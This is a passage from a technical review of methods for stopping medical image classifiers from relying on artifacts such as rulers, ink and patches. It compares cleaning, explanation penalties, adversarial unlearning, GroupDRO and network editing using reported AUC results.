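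Suppose the lesion's appearance indicates the correct class 90% of the time, a ruler 80% and a colour cast 95%. Their strengths, in log odds, are 2.20, 1.39 and 2.94. For a photograph with a helpful ruler and a misleading colour cast, the total is 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.65, and the model is correct. Balancing the rulers across classes removes the 1.39, so the total falls to −0.74 and the model gets the same photograph wrong. Balancing the colour cast instead leaves a total of at least 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so the model is correct even when both shortcuts are misleading. It therefore makes sense to balance the strongest shortcut first.

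In this model, balancing a cue never lowers accuracy on the worst-performing group, though it may lower accuracy on other groups. Deep networks trained on pictures with artificial shortcuts showed the same pattern. When Alavi edited only half the training images in simulations, the balanced cues kept some of their influence. Pasting frames at p = 0.5 should have a similar result.

Edits may also damage the lesion. If one shortcut with reliability q remains, the model can tolerate edits that reverse the lesion's apparent diagnosis as long as they make up no more than (p − q) / (2p − 1) of all edits. With p = 0.9 and the ruler's q = 0.8, the limit is 12.5%. Alavi's full procedure, which uses generated edits, beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than exact edits.

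Replacing the whole background would balance many cues at once, including ones nobody has identified. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a mask to separate the object from its surroundings and swaps the backgrounds during training. For skin images, this could balance patches and rulers beside the lesion across classes, provided the cut edges look the same in both classes. Hair across the lesion, the lesion's magnification and the camera noise within it would move with the lesion to the new background.

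## Training models to ignore the artifact

Balancing an artifact across classes still means editing images, and the edits must look the same in every class. The alternative is to leave the images unchanged and change how the model trains, or edit the trained model, so that the artifact stops affecting its predictions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) calls the first approach data-centric and the second model-centric.

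### The case for leaving the images alone

The simplest argument for training a model to ignore artifacts, instead of erasing them from the images, is that the model cannot learn to recognize fills if no training image contains one.

Another reason to train models to ignore artifacts is that some artifacts lie on top of the object. This is partly why Bissoto and colleagues wanted researchers to deal with bias in a network's features instead of in the pixels. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) adds practical objections. Cropping out ink marks takes an experienced dermatologist, because a careless crop can lose important information. Cutting out the lesion can introduce changes that mislead a classifier. Asking every dermatologist to stop drawing on skin is unrealistic, and stopping might make their own diagnoses worse.

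Some cues are also too widespread to erase. Meister and colleagues call removing gender cues from photographs "largely infeasible", because the cues include objects that a model needs to recognize. They recommend reporting results by group and using methods that account for differences between groups, such as training a separate classifier for each one. Their argument applies better to traces of the camera than to a sticker, which is one object in one place. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies camera traces in vision encoders, the general-purpose networks on which many classifiers are built, and tries to reduce them by adding a training term instead of editing images.

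### Explanation penalties

An explanation penalty adds a second term to the training loss. For the ISIC patches, the loss that Rieger and colleagues use amounts to

L = L_pred(f(x), y) + λ · |β(x_S)|

The first term is the ordinary prediction error. S is the set of pixels in the patch mask, and the importance score β(x_S) estimates how much those pixels contribute to the output. Any contribution from the patch raises the loss, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

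The method splits the signal inside the network into β, which comes from the patch, and γ, which comes from everything else. It carries both parts through every layer, and their sum always equals the layer's normal output. A linear layer W is easy to split, since W(β + γ) = Wβ + Wγ. Nonlinear steps have no unique split, so β is only an estimate.

An older method, Right for the Right Reasons, instead penalizes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a masked pixel changes slightly. Training then requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. The penalty can also miss a shortcut, because a network's output may hardly react to small changes in a patch but still change considerably when the whole patch is removed.

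The table gives the AUCs on ISIC images, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, images with patches dropped | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty on β | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The standard deviations were below 0.006, so the gain of 0.02 over ordinary training is probably real, but it is small. The gain over dropping the images with patches is even smaller. Memory limits may partly explain the gradient penalty's poor result, since they forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate and kept them from searching widely for better settings.

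These figures don't show that the penalized network ignores patches. About half the benign images have a patch, so the AUC on all images is roughly the average of the AUC for benign images with patches and the AUC for those without. This implies that the AUC for benign images with patches was about 0.99 with ordinary training, 0.98 with those images dropped and 0.99 with the penalty. The penalized network therefore ranked these images about as well as the ordinarily trained network, which could use the patches. The lesions beside patches may be easier to classify, or the penalized network may still use the patches to some extent.

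*S²COPE* (2026) tested the method of dropping images by pasting patches beside malignant lesions. It used automatically discovered visual concepts to find images with artifacts, caught 83.4% of them, and retrained a small classifier on the remaining images. Adding a patch made the classifier misclassify 74.9% of the cancers it had got right before the filtering, and 59.9% after it. The patches that the filter missed may have been enough to preserve the shortcut, or a classifier that has rarely seen a patch may react to one unpredictably, as Nauta's retrained model may have done.

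Anders and colleagues doubt that penalties of this kind are reliable. They cite work showing that someone can alter a network to give arbitrary explanations while its predictions stay the same. A harmless-looking explanation therefore does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the patch. Those alterations were deliberate, and ordinary training may never produce one. But the penalty rewards any change that lowers the importance score, whether or not the network relies less on the patch.

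### Adversarial unlearning

Adversarial unlearning needs only a label for whether each image has the artifact, not a mask. A shared part of the network turns the image into features. One small classifier, called a head, uses these features to predict the diagnosis, and a second head uses them to predict whether the artifact is present.

The artifact head trains normally, so it keeps getting better at finding the artifact. The shared part receives the artifact head's gradient with its sign reversed. Each step updates its weights θ by

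θ ← θ − η · (∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − μ · ∂L_artifact/∂θ)

where η is the learning rate and μ is the strength of the reversal. The step makes the features more useful for the diagnosis and less useful for finding the artifact. If training succeeds, even a well-trained artifact head can do no better than guess.

A variant replaces the reversed gradient with a confusion loss. If the artifact head gives probability p that the artifact is present, this loss is

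−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when p is one half. Reversal alone also rewards features that make the head confidently wrong, but a head that is always wrong still reveals the artifact, because flipping its answers makes them all correct. In practice, the head would soon learn to flip them, so training can oscillate without settling.

Complete unlearning would be harmful when the artifact is tied to the diagnosis. If the features carried no information about the ISIC patches, the model could not give any lesion a probability of malignancy above 59%, by the same arithmetic as for cleaned images. Training the artifact head only on benign images would avoid this, because the features would then only have to exclude information about which benign images have patches. On shortcuts more generally, *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025)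 similarly concludes that penalties help, but that future methods need to better balance reducing shortcuts with keeping causal information.

### Trap sets

A model can score well on an ordinary test set by using shortcuts, so unlearning one can lower its score even when the model has improved. Bissoto and colleagues therefore tested unlearning on their trap sets, where the link between artifacts and diagnosis is reversed between training and testing. In a later version of these sets, the correlation between rulers and malignancy was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing. Patches were an exception, with correlations of −0.06 in training and −0.32 in testing, so this kind of trap set can't test for the patch shortcut. Presumably too few malignant images had patches to reverse the link.

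A 2020 study trained a network with seven artifact heads, one for each kind of artifact labelled. The network was trained normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with reversed gradients to make it unlearn the artifacts. The study's results table compares unlearning with ordinary training and with the study's averaged backgrounds, all on ResNet18. The clinical images in the Atlas are ordinary photographs taken without a dermatoscope, the magnifier used for the training images.

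| Method | AUC, trap test | AUC, Atlas dermoscopic images | AUC, Atlas clinical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Adversarial unlearning | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

On the trap test, unlearning only raised the network's performance from slightly below chance to slightly above it, while erasing the background helped much more. On the Atlas, unlearning did best. Any use of the seven artifacts lowers the score on the trap test. On the Atlas, using useful detail in the skin around the lesion also raises the score, but erasing the background destroys that detail. The better method may therefore depend on how misleading the artifacts are where people will use the model.

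A larger network, ResNet152, reached 0.545 on the trap test with unlearning, but the results don't include a ResNet152 trained without it for comparison. Adding training images and using deeper artifact heads didn't help.

### Unlearning one artifact at a time

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei argue that this was not a fair test of unlearning, because seven heads were trained at once and never tested separately, so one bad head could have spoiled the result. They tried single heads with gradient reversal, a confusion loss and a hybrid of the two.

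They first made the shortcuts stronger. For ink, they removed every benign training image with surgical markings and duplicated the malignant ones 20 times, with random alterations. They then tested the networks on 130 lesions that a Heidelberg team had photographed both with and without markings. For rulers, they skewed the training data in a similar way and superimposed rulers on the plain test photographs. The table gives the average AUC over six runs.

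| Training | Plain, ink experiment | With ink | Plain, ruler experiment | With rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

This is much better evidence than a comparison of different images, because each lesion serves as its own control. Ink lowered the AUC of the ordinary network by 0.088 and that of the best treated network by 0.034. For rulers, the drops were 0.168 and 0.041. However, the best method differed between the two artifacts, and a user would need a paired test set like this one to choose one.

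The test lesions were also very easy to classify, and only 23 of them were malignant. Every inked training image was malignant, so features with no information about ink would also have lost some information about cancer. The AUC on plain photographs did not fall, which suggests that the unlearning was incomplete, though partial unlearning may be preferable here.

The same method can target a cue that no mask could cover, though it does not help reliably. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used image dimensions as a stand-in for the type of camera and trained heads to predict them. They tested five network designs on five outside sets of images. The confusion loss beat ordinary training in 18 of the 25 comparisons, and gradient reversal did so in only 10. With ResNeXt-101, the confusion loss raised the AUC on a set of Asian patients from 0.768 to 0.857. With ResNet-101, it lowered the AUC on the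 same set from 0.704 to 0.617 and also did worse than ordinary training on the other four sets.

### Training for the worst group

Another method sorts the training images into groups and concentrates on the group where the model does worst. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* made one group for each combination of the seven artifacts and the diagnosis. That allows 256 groups, of which more than 90 contained training images. A method called GroupDRO then minimizes

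max over groups g of E_g[loss]

where E_g is the average within group g. Suppose a ruler gives the right answer in 900 images and the wrong one in 100. A model that relies on the ruler might have an average loss of 0.1 on the first group and 2.0 on the second, or 0.29 overall. A model that looks at the lesion might have losses of 0.4 and 0.5, or 0.41 overall. Ordinary training prefers the first model because 0.29 is lower than 0.41, while GroupDRO prefers the second because its worst group has a loss of only 0.5.

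GroupDRO works only if the training data includes a group of images in which the artifact points to the wrong label. The ISIC archive has no malignant images with patches, so GroupDRO does not discourage a model from learning that a patch means benign.

On the most strongly biased trap set, GroupDRO raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. The same paper tested erasing the background only in the test images. Its procedure fills everything around the lesion with random coloured noise, then crops and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.72 on these images. GroupDRO and the erasure together reached 0.74.

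Erasing artifacts at test time therefore helped more than training the model to ignore them, and doing both helped little more than erasing alone. The ordinary model had evidently learned useful features of the lesion as well as the shortcuts. The artifacts had been overriding those features, which the model used once the artifacts were gone.

Results differed on four outside test sets. GroupDRO without erasure helped on PH2, where dark corners are common, at every level of training bias. It also helped on one set of clinical photographs when the training bias was high, but not on dermoscopic images with few dark corners and a different style of ruler. Adding the erasure helped on PAD-UFES-20, which has ink markings like those in the training data, and lowered performance on the other three. The paper concludes that the models learned to avoid the artifacts they were trained to avoid, but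 did not rely more on the lesion in general. The training would therefore give a clinic little protection against new artifacts, such as an unfamiliar kind of sticker.

The paper suggests that the erasure did poorly on those three sets because models had been using other cues in the background, which made the ordinary scores too high. Noise and heavy enlargement make the images look unnatural, but the paper describes this as an unlikely cause because the same procedure worked well on the trap sets.

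### Editing a trained network

It's also possible to remove the artifact's signal from a network that has already been trained. Anders and colleagues reuse the direction that separates the features of images with and without the artifact, here called v and scaled to length 1. They insert a step that replaces each feature vector x with

h(x) = x − v · (vᵀx − vᵀz)

where z is the average feature vector of images without the artifact. Every image ends up at the same position along v, and nothing changes in the directions at right angles to it. The later layers can no longer read the artifact from that direction. This version needs no retraining.

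Suppose a network has only two features, one for a patch and one for lesion darkness. An image with a patch has the values (5, 2), and the average clean image has (1, 3). If v is the patch direction, (1, 0), the image becomes (1, 2), so the patch signal drops to the clean average and the darkness signal stays the same. If the classifier instead finds the direction (0.8, 0.6), because lesions beside patches also differ in darkness, the image becomes (2.92, 0.44). Much of the patch signal remains, and most of the darkness signal is lost.

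The method requires every other concept to lie at right angles to the artifact, which Anders and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It is unlikely to hold because other cues co-occur with the artifact. The method can also miss traces of the artifact that the network stores in another direction or layer.

Switching off individual neurons is a cruder method, and it hardly worked in one test. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) identified 40 of the 512 neurons near the end of a melanoma classifier as responding to rulers, plasters or reddened skin, and removed them. The classifier remained highly sensitive to all three, and adding a red tint to images without melanoma still lowered accuracy by more than 20%. The remaining neurons presumably carried the same information.

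Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, combine editing with cleaning. They take an image with the artifact and a cleaned copy of it, and run both through the network. At a chosen layer, the image with the artifact gives an input k\*, and the cleaned copy gives the output v\* that the layer ought to produce. They then change the layer's weights W to

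W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarizes the inputs the layer normally receives, and the method chooses the vector Λ so that k\* produces something close to v\*. For any other input k, the output changes by Λ · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k), which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The best layer to edit varies, so the method estimates which layer contributes most to the difference between the two predictions.

Yang and colleagues report good results with as little as one cleaned image, and they also apply the method to ISIC. This use of cleaning avoids the main danger of a cleaned training set, because the network never trains on thousands of benign images with fills and so can't learn that a fill means benign. Poor cleaning could still do harm. If the cleaned copy contains a blue rim, the edit will make the layer treat a patch like a blue rim, a colour the network may already associate with benign lesions.

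### What each approach requires

Training a model to ignore an artifact takes much of the same preparation as erasing it. An explanation penalty, like inpainting, needs a mask for every affected image. If a mask misses the rim of a patch, the penalty doesn't cover the rim, and the network can still use it. The benchmarks in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) also depend on marked regions. Software separated the plant from the background in the plant photographs, and people identified the shortcuts in the ImageNet pictures.

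Unlearning and GroupDRO need only yes-or-no labels for the artifact. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei call labelling every training image by hand a drawback, though they note that untrained people can often do it quickly. They found ink by its colour and checked the results, but labelled rulers entirely by hand. Newer methods reduce this work. *SpurCon* (2026) uses a large pretrained network to predict the artifact labels from a few examples, then trains the classifier not to group images by artifact. It reports better results than earlier methods on three datasets, two of them medical, and shorter training times. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to help correct classifiers, including one trained on ISIC images with patches. These methods still depend on a person or model identifying which artifact to look for.

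| Method | Needed for the training data | If the artifact appears in only one class | New images with the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Masks | Works if the fills leave no usable trace | Need cleaning |
| Explanation penalty | Masks | Works if the importance score is accurate | Can stay as they are |
| Adversarial unlearning | Yes-or-no labels | Can remove diagnostic information too | Can stay as they are |
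| GroupDRO | Yes-or-no labels | Fails, because the misleading group is empty | Can stay as they are |
| Removing a feature direction | Yes-or-no labels | Works if the direction contains nothing else | Can stay as they are |
| Editing a layer's weights | One or a few cleaned images | Works if the cleaned copies are good | Can stay as they are |

The last column shows an advantage of training a model to ignore the artifact. A clinic would have to remove patches from its photographs before using Nauta's retrained model, but not before using a model that has properly learned to ignore them.

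Cleaning works with any model. A team can clean a dataset once and release it, and others can train any network on it, even one whose training code they can't modify. With a penalty or an artifact head, developers have to repeat the setup and tuning for every new network, and Bevan's results with ResNet-101 show that this can go badly. Jin and colleagues also point out that changes to the training data can always be combined with a method that changes the model.

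Mikolaj and colleagues defend fixing the data in their case. They agree that robust algorithms would be desirable, but object that existing ones rely heavily on application-specific knowledge, such as how to separate the artifact from the rest of the image. They argue that these algorithms don't carry over to calipers that lie on the anatomy.

This objection rules out methods that train a network to use only the anatomical region, since the calipers lie within it. It is weaker against a penalty on the caliper pixels alone, and Mikolaj and colleagues already had masks for those pixels from inpainting. A better reason to clean these images is that every training image in their first experiment had markings. An artifact head that predicts whether markings are present would have had nothing to learn, and GroupDRO could not have formed a group of images without markings. To use either method,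 someone would have had to label the wording of the markings and the layout of the calipers instead.

### Erasing and ignoring on the same X-rays

No published experiment seems to compare inpainting against an explanation penalty or unlearning using the same masks, network and test images. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) comes closest, comparing five treatments on chest X-rays. All used ResNet18, the same masks and the same kind of search for good settings, with ten training runs each.

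Masked training erases everything outside the region that matters by shuffling the pixels there, in a new order each time. Shuffling destroys any object in that area but keeps the overall range of brightness. The trained network then has to classify unaltered X-rays.

The other four treatments show the network the whole image. Two are gradient penalties, Right for the Right Reasons and a similar method called GradMask. One is an adversary that tries to tell the features of masked images from those of whole ones. The last, ActDiff, adds the penalty

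λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖

where o is the network's internal features. The network has to compute nearly the same features whether or not it can see the surroundings.

In the first task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in testing 90% came from the other. A circular mask hid the edges of the image. In the second task, detecting pneumonia, the misleading cue was the direction of the X-ray beam, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease. For comparison, the team made versions of both tasks without the misleading link. The table gives average AUCs.

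| Training | Heart, misleading link | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, misleading link | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversary | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Neither approach was clearly better. On the heart task, masked training had the highest average, but its runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.09) that its lead over GradMask is weak evidence that it works better. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff did best, and its lead over masked training is about twice the standard error.

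The team chose settings using validation images in which the link was reversed, as in the test. Someone with an ordinary biased dataset would have no such images to tune on, so all the treatments would probably do worse in practice.

On the heart task, no treatment came close to the 0.93 that ordinary training achieved without the misleading link. The circle hid the shoulders and the corners, but each hospital's contrast and sharpness also affect the pixels inside it. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalization may not always be in a specific part of the image. If so, a better mask wouldn't help, whether it is used to erase pixels or to define a penalty.

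With masked training, performance on the pneumonia task fell to chance when there was no misleading link to remove. The geometry of the masks may have given the network a new shortcut. Only X-rays with pneumonia have boxes around signs of disease, so if the team treated healthy X-rays differently, the network could have learned to look for an unshuffled box. Ordinary test images contain no such boxes, so the network would have had no basis for its predictions.

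ActDiff could have a similar problem on the ISIC patches. Its penalty requires a network to treat a patch and its fill alike, and a network can do that perfectly while using both as signs of a benign lesion. The malignant images would need matched fills here too.

Viviano and colleagues also measured whether the treatments made networks rely on the region inside the mask. They marked the pixels that mattered most to each prediction, then divided the area where these pixels overlapped the mask by the total area the two covered. On the pneumonia task with the misleading link, ActDiff had the best AUC, but by one common measure of importance its overlap was 0.02, compared with 0.05 for ordinary training. By another measure, GradMask had the best overlap, 0.17, but its AUC was no better than chance. Heatmaps like the ones Rieger and colleagues used to check their penalized network are therefore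 weak evidence that a network has stopped using an artifact.
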